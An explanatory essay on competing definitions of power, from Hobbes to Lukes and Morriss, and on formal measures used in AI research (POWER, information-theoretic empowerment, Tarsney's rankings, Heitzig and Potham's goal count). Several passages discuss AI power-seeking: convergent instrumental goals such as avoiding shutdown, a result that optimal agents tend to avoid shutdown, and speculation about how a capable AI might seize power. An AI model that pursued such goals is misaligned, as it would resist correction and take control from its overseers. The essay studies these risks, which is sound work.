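# Power as the ability to accomplish goals, and whether that definition fits AI's social effects

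## Why the definition of power matters for judging AI

Political philosophers and social scientists have never agreed on what power is. Writers in one tradition define it as the ability to bring about outcomes, while those in another define it as a relation in which some people have control over others. Much writing on artificial intelligence (AI) follows the first tradition and treats power as the ability to accomplish goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which proposes AI agents that would protect human power, treats the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals as the key aspect of power. The choice of definition matters in practice because the same AI system can raise a person's power on one definition and lower it on another.

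Suppose a company releases an AI tool that lets people write software or draft contracts they could not before. One observer concludes that the tool empowers its users because they can do more. Another concludes that it disempowers them because they now rely on the company and their employers need them less. The observers may agree on all the facts, and their conclusions can both be true, because the first is considering what users can accomplish and the second is considering their position relative to the company and their employers.

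Public arguments about AI often depend on how power is defined, without mentioning the definition. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that his company would build AI that "empowers everyone", which *Personal Superintelligence* (Zuckerberg, 2025) contrasts with AI as "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". But one tool can do both if it helps people work faster and employers then stop hiring those same people. In a later letter, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he argued that distributing AI broadly is a safeguard against concentrated power. Broad distribution spreads the ability to do things, but the supplier can still cut users off unless they hold their own copies. Whether that amounts to concentrated power depends on the definition.

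Researchers who define their terms carefully can also reach opposite verdicts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, introduces the term "situational disempowerment", which concerns outcomes rather than capacities. In one of its examples, a person who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment about it. If the comment misrepresents the person's values, the researchers count this as disempowerment, even though the person could still have written a faithful one. They do not count losing a skill as disempowerment in itself. The measures in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), by contrast, depend on the effective number of goals that people can attain. By such a measure, someone who loses a skill loses power whenever the loss puts a goal out of reach, while the person whose comment was misrepresentative may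 have lost none.

Such differences arise partly because people use the concept of power for different purposes. The political philosopher Peter Morriss identified three, which Hayward and Lukes (2012) summarize in *Nobody to Shoot?*. In practical matters, people want to know what they and others can do. In Brian Barry's example, the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. In moral matters, people want to know whom to hold responsible. When they evaluate a society, they want to know how its arrangements treat the people who live in it.

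Judgments about AI's social effects are mostly of this last, evaluative kind. Morriss separated two complaints that such judgments can make: people may lack the power to meet their own needs and wants, or they may be in someone else's power. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, quotes his remark that these "are not the same and need not be found together". A castaway on a barren island may be unable to meet his needs though he is in no one's power, while a rich courtier can meet most of his needs and wants but is in the power of a capricious king. Theorists have since named parts of the second complaint, including dependence, where one party needs what another controls and cannot get it elsewhere, and domination, where one party is subject to another's inadequately controlled power to interfere.

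Lukes accepts that powerlessness need not be anyone's doing, and he calls the contrary assumption "the paranoid fallacy". But he doubts that the complaint that people lack power can be separated as cleanly as Morriss thought from the complaint that others have power over them. Poor tenants in large cities lack decent housing partly because landlords discriminate and officials take bribes, and Lukes counts as powerful those who could remedy such a problem and fail to. His example shows that the two problems often share a cause, but they are still distinct, because a rent subsidy might get a tenant a flat and leave her as exposed as before to the landlord's whims.

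The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) explains that one can judge a conception of power by how well it serves a theorist's task, which is enough to explain why several definitions coexist. Lukes goes further, calling power an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that reasonable people may agree on the facts and still disagree about where power lies because they disagree morally and politically. He adds that the way people think about power can itself help to maintain existing power structures or challenge them. This matters for AI because a firm that sells new abilities has an interest in measuring power by ability.

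### Agents, outcomes and goals

In this literature, an agent is someone or something that can act on intentions. Fire has the power to burn wood, but it is not an agent, so its power is not the kind at issue. Lukes counts states, associations and social movements as agents if their members can coordinate well enough to act together. Whether an AI system can be an agent is a separate and harder question.

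An outcome is a state of affairs that comes about, such as a signed contract or a lost election. A goal is an outcome that an agent wants or, on some accounts, might come to want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* defines a goal about as simply as possible, as a representation of what a person would like the world to be like.

The difference between outcomes and goals matters because people cause many things they never wanted. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a man who pulls out his wallet to give alms and is robbed by a thief. The man helped cause the robbery, since it would not have happened if he had kept the wallet in his pocket, but he exercised no power in doing so. If he had been an undercover police officer luring a known mugger, pulling out the wallet would have been an exercise of power. Abizadeh concludes that the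 core of an agent's power is the capacity to obtain what the agent might want.

Lukes defines power more broadly. When a company raises its prices or moves its investments, it creates and removes opportunities for people it has never heard of. He thinks it implausible to deny that some of these effects are manifestations of the company's power, if they were foreseeable. A definition based on goals accounts for such effects less easily than one based on outcomes, because they may not have been anyone's goal. Many of AI companies' effects on labour markets may be of this kind.

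### Power-to, power-over and power-with

Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes. Power-over is one agent's ability to affect what another agent does, has or wants. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) finds both ideas in Thomas Hobbes. In 1640 Hobbes wrote that power is simply the excess of one man's power above another's, since equal and opposed powers destroy each other. In *Leviathan* (1651), he described it as a person's means to obtain some future apparent good. The first definition makes a person's power relative to other people's, while the second allows everyone's power to grow at once.

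Power-with is the ability to bring about outcomes with the assistance of others. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, says the phrase seems to go back to a 1925 paper by Mary Parker Follett. Abizadeh uses the idea to challenge a common assumption, which he traces to Max Weber, that social power always means the capacity to overcome resistance. People often get things done because others help them, whether through a joint plan or looser coordination, and he sees no reason to deny that this is power too.

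The philosopher Amy Allen, whom Parietti quotes, treats power-to, power-with and power-over as distinguishable features of a situation, not as separate types of power, so it would be a mistake to sort powerful people by these labels. A newspaper editor, for example, can get a story into print (power-to), but only with the help of reporters and printers (power-with), and she can send a reporter to a town he would rather avoid (power-over).

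Theorists still argue about how power-to and power-over are related. Lukes now holds that power-over is one kind of power-to: the ability to have others in one's power by constraining their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg among those who think the two concepts are fundamentally different. Even if Lukes is right, a tally of everything an agent can do would not show how much of it is control over other people, so someone worried about control would have to look for it separately.

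A related dispute concerns how far a person's abilities are her own, given how much people rely on one another. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss treats this interdependence as a substantive fact about the world that does not change power's status as an ability concept. On his view, a person who can do something only because others cooperate still has the ability to do it. That seems right, and it means that relying on an AI service does not prove that the user's new abilities are unreal. It leaves open how that reliance affects her standing with the people who run the service.

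### Having power, using it and owning the means to it

An agent can have power without ever using it. Abizadeh gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill could refuse to use that power, but he could not get rid of it unless the law changed.

Morriss warned of two confusions. The exercise fallacy is to equate a power with the occasions on which someone uses it. The vehicle fallacy is to equate a power with the resources that give it, such as money or weapons. Lukes connects both with a 1975 passage by the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who found the first mistake in Hume and the second in Descartes. Among social scientists, Lukes finds the exercise fallacy in Robert Dahl and other students of political behaviour, who equated power with success in decision-making. Their approach can miss the power of a group that nobody dares to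 oppose, because such a group may never have to win a vote. To illustrate the vehicle fallacy, Lukes uses Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United States discovered that having far superior forces was not the same as having power.

Both confusions are easy to make with AI. A complete log of what people did with an assistant is a record of exercises of power. It omits what those people could have done but did not, and what the provider could have done to them. Counting how many people have access to a model is counting vehicles, or resources. When Zuckerberg writes of Meta's ability to deliver new technology to billions of people, he describes the spread of a resource. How much power it brings them depends on what they can accomplish with it.

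Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, disputes that the second confusion is a fallacy, arguing that one can measure power by resources if one measures them relationally. The power of money, for instance, depends on how it is distributed. A sum that makes someone the richest person in a village may not buy a garage in the capital. Dowding's approach is useful for measuring power in practice, since resources are easier to observe than abilities. But a count of subscribers or computer chips alone is still inadequate, because it leaves out what everybody else has.

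A claim that someone has a power is also incomplete unless it states the circumstances in which they have it. Lukes distinguishes what an agent can bring about under actual conditions from what it can bring about across a range of conditions. A sailor who can cross the bay only in fair weather is less able than one who can also cross it in a gale, though both can cross on a calm day. Similarly, what a user can do with an online AI service depends on the service remaining available.

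### Ana and her assistant

Suppose a translator named Ana can reliably complete 4 kinds of project alone and 16 with an AI assistant. These figures count the kinds of project she could complete if she took them on, not the projects she has finished or been offered.

The company that provides the assistant also gains, going from 64 attainable projects to 1,024. This count is a simplification because it gives every project the same weight, and a longer list of projects does not always mean greater power. Lukes points out that a judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one who can choose only among a wider range of lesser sentences.

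The provider can withdraw the assistant at any time, without a reason or Ana's consent. It may also keep providing it to her for the rest of her career.

Ana's own skills fade. She can still complete 16 kinds of project with the assistant, but without it she could now complete only 2, half as many as before she had it. Her clients still want translations, but they have more and more ways of getting them without her.

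## What it means to define power as the ability to accomplish goals

Counting the kinds of project Ana could complete measures her power by the goals she can reach. This idea is centuries old, but writers have meant different things by it. Some meant that powerful people achieve what they want. Others meant that powerful people could achieve many different things if they chose to, and others defined power without referring to what people want. The choice of definition rarely matters in ordinary cases, but in harder ones it determines who counts as powerful.

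### From Hobbes to Morriss

Hobbes opens the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* by defining power as the means to some future apparent good. The good is "apparent" because it only has to seem good to the person pursuing it. He divides the means into natural powers, such as strength, prudence and eloquence, and instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people use to acquire more power. Power therefore tends to grow, and he compares it to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes.

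In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, the political theorist James Read (2011) observes that Hobbes's definition is purely one of power-to, and explains that persuasion, payment and threats all qualify as means. But much of the list that follows the definition concerns other people. Hobbes counts servants and friends as power because they add their strength to a man's own, and a reputation for power as power because it attracts people who need protection. He thought the greatest human power was the combined power of many people, united by consent, as in a commonwealth.

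In *The Forms of Power*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) defined power as "the production of intended effects". He inferred that power is a quantity, though one that people can compare only roughly. If two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. But suppose two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich. If one succeeds only at painting and the other only at getting rich, Russell saw no way to estimate which has more power. Mathematicians would call this a partial ordering, because one set of achievements ranks above another only if it contains everything in the other and more, and many pairs have no ranking.

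In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff adopts Russell's definition but misquotes it as "the ability to produce intended effects". The misquotation improves the definition, because Russell wrote of production rather than the ability to produce. On his wording, people have power only while they are using it, which is Morriss's exercise fallacy. Domhoff also reports that another sociologist, Dennis Wrong, defined power as the capacity to produce "intended and foreseen effects on others", in order to exclude accidental success. Domhoff considers this a slight alteration, but the words "on others" exclude far more than accidents, including intended and foreseen effects on things other than people, such as a farmer draining a marsh.

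In *Toward a theory of social power*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1972) wanted a theory that could help with political questions, such as how far a power elite dominates a country. He kept the link between power and wanting but made it hypothetical. Someone has power over an outcome E only if E would occur if she wanted it to and would not occur if she wanted it not to.

Morriss removed the agent's wants from the definition. Abizadeh quotes him as defining power as a capacity "to effect outcomes", where "effect" means to bring about, not just to affect or influence. The political scientist James March had a similar idea. According to William Riker's article *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, March understood power as the ability to restrict outcomes, so someone who cannot narrow the range of possible outcomes has no control over the future.

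### Three versions and three cases

These texts contain three versions of the definition. The actual-goals version defines an agent's power as its ability to achieve the goals it has. Russell's definition is of this kind, since he compares people by the desires they satisfy. The possible-goals version defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals that the agent might have. Goldman's test and Hobbes's talk of future goods both fit this version. Morriss's outcomes version defines power as the ability to effect outcomes, whether or not the agent wants them or ever will.

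By Goldman's test, getting what one wants is not enough for power. If a farmer wants rain and it rains, she gets what she wanted, but she fails the test because it would have rained even if she had wanted a dry day. A neighbour with a sluice gate passes because he can make his field wet or dry as he chooses. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert includes the same requirement in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, which defines agents as having power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine *whether* it occurs. Some theorists would say that the farmer was lucky, and Lukes and Haglund (2012) ask in *Power and Luck* when that is the right word.

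Stated this simply, Goldman's test has a weakness because it considers only what people want, not what they do. Imagine a boy whose grandmother watches his face and buys him whatever he seems to want. He would get a kite if he wanted one and not otherwise, so he passes the test without doing anything. *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (Braham, 2004) offers a stricter formula, which requires that the person have an available action that would produce the outcome, and that the outcome would not come about without that action. On that formula, the boy has power over the kite only if he can do something to get it, such as asking.

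It can also be unclear when someone has a power. In *Power, time, and cost*, Goldman discusses the philosopher David Braybrooke's objection that people who can acquire a power do not yet have it. For example, a woman who could learn Portuguese in a year cannot negotiate in Portuguese today. Gilabert suggests specifying both when a person has the power and when the outcome would happen, which resolves most of the difficulty. The woman has power today over whether she negotiates in Portuguese next year, but not over whether she does so this afternoon.

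Suppose a clerk accidentally spills coffee on a control panel and blacks out a city. She did not want a blackout, so on the actual-goals version the accident does not show that she had power. On the possible-goals version, she had the power to black out the city even before the spill if she knew what the panel did, because she could have done it whenever she liked. If she did not know, she lacked that power, because wanting a blackout would not have led her to the panel.

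The clerk is a problem for the outcomes version, since she did bring about a large outcome and could do it again with the same movement of her arm. Gilabert avoids this problem by requiring that the agent act voluntarily. If someone accidentally falls into a pond and her body displaces water, he does not count this as the relevant kind of power. His requirement excludes side effects, such as those of Lukes's company when it moves its investments, but he includes them as a separate item in a list of questions to ask about any power.

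The last case is a person who can do something they will never want to do. In a joint chapter, Braham and the economist Manfred Holler imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop that holds *Treasure Island* and a recording of a Wagner opera. Robinson dislikes Wagner and always reads. On the actual-goals version, his ability to watch the opera adds nothing to his power. Braham and Holler think this confuses disinclination with inability, and they compare it to a Lewis Carroll joke in which Bruno says he can learn if he likes but can't if he doesn't like. They make an exception for a real phobia. If Robinson could not bring himself to play the recording under any circumstances, watching the opera would not be one of his options.

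This matters in the study of voting. Suppose a motion passes if A supports it together with B or C or both. A can offer B a tiny share of the gains, and B will accept, because otherwise C will. The economists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén inferred that B and C have almost no power. Braham and Holler reply that B could still defeat the motion by leaving a coalition of A and B. The absolute Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts such opportunities. Each voter belongs to four possible coalitions, including the one where they are alone. A's departure would turn a winning coalition into a losing one in three of A's four coalitions, and B's departure would do so in one of B's four, so A scores 3/4 and B scores 1/4.

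Napel and Widgrén's analysis is better for predicting who will get the money. But B's score of 1/4 measures what the voting rules allow B to do, so it would be the same if B were too proud to accept a small share. Judging whether the rules are fair requires a measure that does not depend on B's temperament.

The actual-goals version is therefore the weakest of the three for judging social arrangements. It also implies that the assistant gave Ana no power if she never wanted to take on anything beyond the 4 kinds of project she could do alone. The possible-goals version avoids this, but anyone who uses it has to decide which possible goals count and how much, as AI researchers must when they turn the definition into a formula. The outcomes version has the same problem on a larger scale. Robinson can arrange the pebbles on his beach in millions of ways, but few people would consider him powerful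 because of that. For most social questions the possible-goals version seems the best of the three, since it covers unused abilities but is still tied to what people might care about.

### The case for the definition

One strong argument for defining power by goals or outcomes is that the definition covers many ways of exercising power. Gilabert makes this argument against the philosopher Rainer Forst, who holds that people exercise power only by influencing what others see as reasons. On Forst's view, a dictator who threatens a dissident exercises power, but a dictator who has the dissident shot more likely shows that his power has broken down. Gilabert answers that the threat works only if the dissident believes the dictator can carry it out, and that dictators acquire rifles partly to use them. If power is the ability to determine outcomes, threatening, shooting and persuading are all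 exercises of it.

If power is the ability to accomplish goals, then building a dam and keeping a New Year's resolution are both exercises of power, because the outcomes need not involve anyone else. This breadth is useful even to people mainly interested in politics, since a society's technology limits how it can organise itself. A definition that mentions only relations between people, such as Dahl's in *The Concept of Power*, leaves technological power to be described in other terms. Braham, like Lukes, treats power-over as a kind of power-to, and points out that not all power-to is power-over, since someone may be able to throw a rock 20 metres without having power over anybody.

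The definition also allows everyone to gain power at once. Read shows how widespread the opposite assumption has been, from ancient Javanese culture to Machiavelli and recent scholars of international relations. One of these scholars, Robert Gilpin, wrote that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss, even if both are growing richer. *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation, argues that if power means the capacity to realise an intention, everyone's power can in principle increase, though scarcity, conflict and desire constrain this in practice.

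Gilpin's cases are consistent with this. If two states each want military supremacy, only one can have it, and whatever brings one closer to it sets the other back. If both want to end an epidemic, the same vaccine can help both. Defining power as an advantage over others makes it competitive by definition. On a goal-based definition, whether people are competing for power depends on what they want and what is scarce.

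Anyone also has reason to want power defined this way, because it is a means to whatever they care about, even if they have no wish to control others, as many people don't. In a related criticism of her own field, the psychologist Felicia Pratto (2020) argues that research on interdependence has concentrated on which party in a relationship has more power, when it could have asked what makes a party able to meet its needs, given its capacities and environment. Needs are narrower than goals, but by either standard we can judge how much power a person has without comparing them with a partner or rival.

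People may value power without having a use for it in mind. Braham's example is the design of voting rules. People care how the rules distribute voting power, though they do not know which issues will come up or whether the members want the power. The possible-goals version of the definition accounts for this well, because a vote is worth having if one might someday want to use it.

Another advantage of this definition is that people can measure power without first deciding whether it is legitimate. Hobbes remarked that people honour great and difficult actions as signs of power whether the actions are just or unjust, and that ancient poets celebrated Mercury for his thefts. Gilabert's definition also has no moral conditions, and it covers rational persuasion as well as force and manipulation. Two people who disagree about whether a government deserves its power can therefore agree about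 how much it has. But they cannot learn from the total how much of that power rests on consent and how much on fear.

Parietti objects that nearly all such definitions are circular. "Can" means "has the power to", so saying that people have power if they can get what they want amounts to saying that they have power if they have the power to get it. Goldman's test partly avoids this objection because it is about what would happen if a person wanted something and doesn't use the word "can". Parietti would answer that such a test gives the conditions for saying that someone has power but doesn't explain what power is. He may be right, but those conditions are most of what we need to judge whether a person's power has risen or fallen.

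### Freedom, resources and intelligence

Braham defines freedom as not being prevented from doing or having something. On that definition, the power to do something implies the freedom to do it, but not the reverse. Nobody prevents untrained people from composing a symphony, yet most of them could not do it. Freedom and power are less distinct on broader accounts of freedom. The economist Amartya Sen understands freedom partly as what a person is actually able to do or be, which he calls capabilities, and Dowding argues in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that these capabilities can be reduced to power.

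Hobbes blurred the distinction between power and resources by calling the means themselves power. But he noticed that riches are power only when their owner is generous, because generosity gains him friends and servants, while a miser's wealth exposes him to envy "as a prey". Wealth can therefore endanger its owner, which is a good reason to avoid what Morriss called the vehicle fallacy, the mistake of equating power with the resources that produce it.

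Intelligence is harder to separate from power, because people who write about AI often define intelligence in nearly the same words. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence was. He answered that it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. His questioner then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had accidentally defined power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

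If we instead define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts, Patel notes, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Physicists, for example, do not run the world. He thinks power comes more from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Hobbes said much the same about commonwealths, and rated the sciences as "small power" because few people can recognise them.

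Patel is right that his first definition is inadequate, but it needs only a small change. Stalin achieved his goals as the head of a party and a secret police. To assess his intelligence, we would ask how well he would have done from many other positions, including ones with no subordinates and little money. Both power and intelligence concern achieving goals, but power includes the agent's circumstances, which we try to discount when assessing intelligence.

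Patel accepts that an AI system could seek power, but he doubts that training systems to be very good at tasks such as coding does much to make them powerful. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. The distinction between intelligence and power supports part of his view, because becoming more intelligent does not by itself give an agent authority or money.

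But it does not show that intelligence would fail to bring them. Patel's evidence is about humans, who differ in intelligence far less from one another than they might from a future AI. A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum post added that scientific ability and political skill usually belong to different people, but one AI model could combine them and run as thousands of cooperating copies. No definition of power can settle whether such a system could gain authority, because that is an empirical question.

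### An emperor, a founder and a farmer

In *Three Notions of “Power”*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) uses three historical figures to make a different distinction. The first is Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, who had power in the form of dominance. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him and brought gifts, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more. Wentworth suggests that the emperor's dominance did not give him much bargaining power. The example is not clear-cut, since the emperor may have wanted the show of submission and thought it worth the gifts he gave.

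Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power, which is the ability to get things from others in trade. Facebook bought his company for $1 billion in 2012, when it had only 13 employees. The sale presumably made him very rich, but he had little of an emperor's power to make people obey. Wentworth argues that in a large market, bargaining power reduces roughly to a single quantity, money, because everything for sale has a price.

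During a smallpox outbreak in 1774, an English dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty protected his wife and children by deliberately infecting them with cowpox, a milder disease that he knew could make them immune. Edward Jenner popularised the method about 20 years later. Louis XV of France also died of smallpox in 1774, and neither his authority nor his wealth could save him. Jesty could not have bought immunity either, because hardly anyone knew how to provide it and buyers could not tell real remedies from fake ones. Wentworth concludes that power, defined as the ability to accomplish goals, has many dimensions, since the ability to prevent smallpox cannot easily be turned into the ability to reverse ageing.

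Jesty had power because he could determine whether his children were protected from smallpox. Calling this "getting what you want" is slightly misleading, because they might have escaped smallpox without the cowpox, and then he would have got what he wanted without having any power over it.

On a goal-based definition, dominance and money are also forms of power, because both help people accomplish goals. This breadth is attractive, but it brings back Russell's problem of the two artists. Jesty could not raise an army as Louis could, but he could protect his family from smallpox, which Louis had no way to protect himself against. Nobody can say which man was more powerful without first deciding how much each ability matters.

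The distinction also affects what people expect from AI. Wentworth guesses that most people who imagine an AI seizing power picture a display of dominance, and that a highly capable AI would rely more on bargaining and on getting things done directly. A commenter on his essay thinks he has this backwards, because dominance underlies defence, law and taxation and so will remain crucial, while cheap intelligence will make insights like Jesty's available to everybody. Both are guesses, but the commenter's is stronger on bargaining, because money is worth little to its owner unless someone enforces property rights and contracts.

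## How AI research turns goal achievement into a measure

Nobody knows what a future AI will want, so it is hard to predict what it will seek. AI safety researchers, who study how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, therefore looked for things that would be useful to an agent whatever its goals were. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives.

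With this definition, researchers can identify some things a system has reason to seek even if they don't know its final goals. A system that tries to cure malaria has little in common with one that tries to win at chess, but both would benefit from more computing power, and neither will succeed if somebody switches it off. Safety researchers call aims like gaining computing power and avoiding shutdown convergent instrumental goals, because agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt them as means.

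*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". It also quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's warning that this claim is trivially true if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively. To predict anything, researchers need a way to tell which of two situations gives an agent more power before they know which one the agent prefers.

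Carlsmith's definition resembles Hobbes's because both treat power as the means to many ends. The formal measures instead describe what an agent can bring about from a given situation.

### POWER: averaging over reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an early and influential measure called POWER. The paper models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and, for each state, a set of actions that determine which state comes next, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function R represents a goal by giving each state a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1.

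Let V(s) be the largest discounted total that an agent starting in state s can expect to collect. This represents how well the agent could do at one goal. To represent its ability to achieve goals in general, Turner and colleagues average over a probability distribution of reward functions. With E standing for that average, the formula is:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and can't control that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

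Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so its reward per step averages 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and remain there will choose the better one. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so this agent's POWER is 2/3. With k states to choose from, POWER is k/(k + 1), so each extra option raises it by less than the one before.

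Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function favours shutdown, the shutdown state has the most POWER. They therefore take any distribution and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If one state offers a copy of another's options plus others, at least as many shuffles give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. They prove a similar result about behaviour, which implies that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid immediate death, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

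POWER is a possible-goals version of the definition because it covers goals the agent does not have. Its main formula assumes that the agent always acts optimally, but people do not always do so. It also describes a single agent, so it does not show whether one agent's gain is another's loss.

### Empowerment: influence without goals

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure defined without reference to goals. A later introduction, *Empowerment* (2013), describes the basic idea as measuring how much an agent influences its environment and how much of that influence it can perceive.

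The mathematics comes from information theory, which studies communication. It treats the world as a channel that carries a message from an agent's actions to a later state. Let A be the action and S the later state. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is the number of bits by which learning the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the state. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, meaning the highest mutual information that the agent could produce by randomising among its actions in any way it liked:

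Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions for A

If four buttons each turn on a different light, you can tell from the lights which button the agent pressed, and empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four turn on the same light, empowerment is 0. Randomising the agent's choice is only a way to calculate the capacity, and doesn't imply that the agent really chooses at random.

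Empowerment has the advantage of not requiring a list of the agent's possible goals, but someone still has to decide which parts of the future count. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the features of the future state that the agent seeks to control. Choosing a sensor requires much the same judgement as choosing a list of goals, because both depend on a view of what matters.

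Without such a judgement, useless influence counts as much as any other. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that has two options. It can give a person a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of her four possible goals, while blocking all four goals. She can flip one switch or none on each of three turns, so she has eight choices per turn and an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Or the robot can freeze the board and let her attain whichever goal she has. She can then reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which makes 13 possible courses of events and an empowerment of log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits.

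A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches. The example of Robinson Crusoe's pebbles shows the same problem with Morriss's outcomes version of the definition, which empowerment essentially formalises.

Outcomes can also reflect what a person wants without her having the power to get it. Suppose a panel has one button for heating and one for light, and someone has crossed the wires. An observer who knew about the fault could still work out what the user wanted from what happened, but the user would never get it. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' numerical version, outcomes carry 0.9 bits of information about her goal with either wiring, but she succeeds 90% of the time when the wiring is correct and never when the wires are crossed. The example assumes that she keeps pressing the same buttons. If she discovered the fault, she could press the other one, so her power depends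 on what she knows, as it did for the clerk at the control panel.

These cases are deliberately awkward. The same researchers also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked 50 situations in each environment by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with goal attainment. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Empowerment is therefore a rough guide to people's ability to achieve goals when they can have little useless influence, and a bad one when they can have a lot.

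### Tarsney's ranking of situations

Tarsney wanted a definition that relied on fewer assumptions about an agent's goals and environment than POWER does. He represents a situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow yields a lottery, a list of the outcomes with their probabilities. On his account, an agent has more power when a wider set of lotteries is available to it.

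In the simplest case, one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others. A traveller with a bicycle and a train ticket can do anything she could do with the bicycle alone. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the wider set. If the wider set extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, an agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes is practically certain to choose the wider set and will accept at least a small risk to get it. He suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect. Survival usually counts as more power too, because an agent that survives could still choose to do nothing.

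Such clear cases are rare, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney can rank more situations by letting outcomes swap labels, so that control over one set of outcomes can count as equal to control over another. But he proves that no ranking can both compare every pair of situations and predict which one agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose.

His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four prizes, it concerns two offers. The first lets you rule out one prize and then gives you one of the other three at random. The second lets you pick a prize and gives you a 1/2 chance of getting it, with a 1/6 chance of each of the others. The first offer is better if you dread one prize and would be happy with any other, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of getting the one you dread. The second is better if you want only one of the prizes,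 because it raises your chance of getting it from 1/3 to 1/2.

Which offer agents tend to choose depends on whether most of them are easy or hard to please. One could force a complete ranking, for instance by averaging the highest probability with which an agent can bring about each possible event, but the ranking would not reliably predict what agents choose. Russell found no way to compare his two artists, and Tarsney's result suggests this is because some comparisons require information about what agents want.

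The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better by its own standards than to have it. Tarsney concludes that his results apply more to AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than to systems in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

Under this definition, several people can each have absolute power over the same thing. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza.

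### Heitzig and Potham's count of attainable goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham wanted instead to design AI systems that protect human power, so they needed a measure of that power that gives a number for every situation, including those that Tarsney's rankings leave unranked. They proposed one in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and derived it more fully in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

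For each possible goal g, they define a capability C(g). This is the probability that a person would attain g if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Her individual power I is then:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Σ sums over all her possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is an exponent greater than 1. Because the logarithm has base 2, each doubling of the sum adds one bit of power. The exponent gives extra weight to goals she can attain reliably. If ζ is 2, a goal she can attain with certainty adds 1 to the sum, while a goal she can attain with probability 1/2 adds only 1/4.

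If we ignore discounting and goals already attained, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. A person with four possible outcomes, each attainable with probability 1/2, has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. An example is someone who can choose which of two coins to toss, where each face of each coin leads to a different outcome. She has the same score as someone who faces a single certain outcome and cannot change it.

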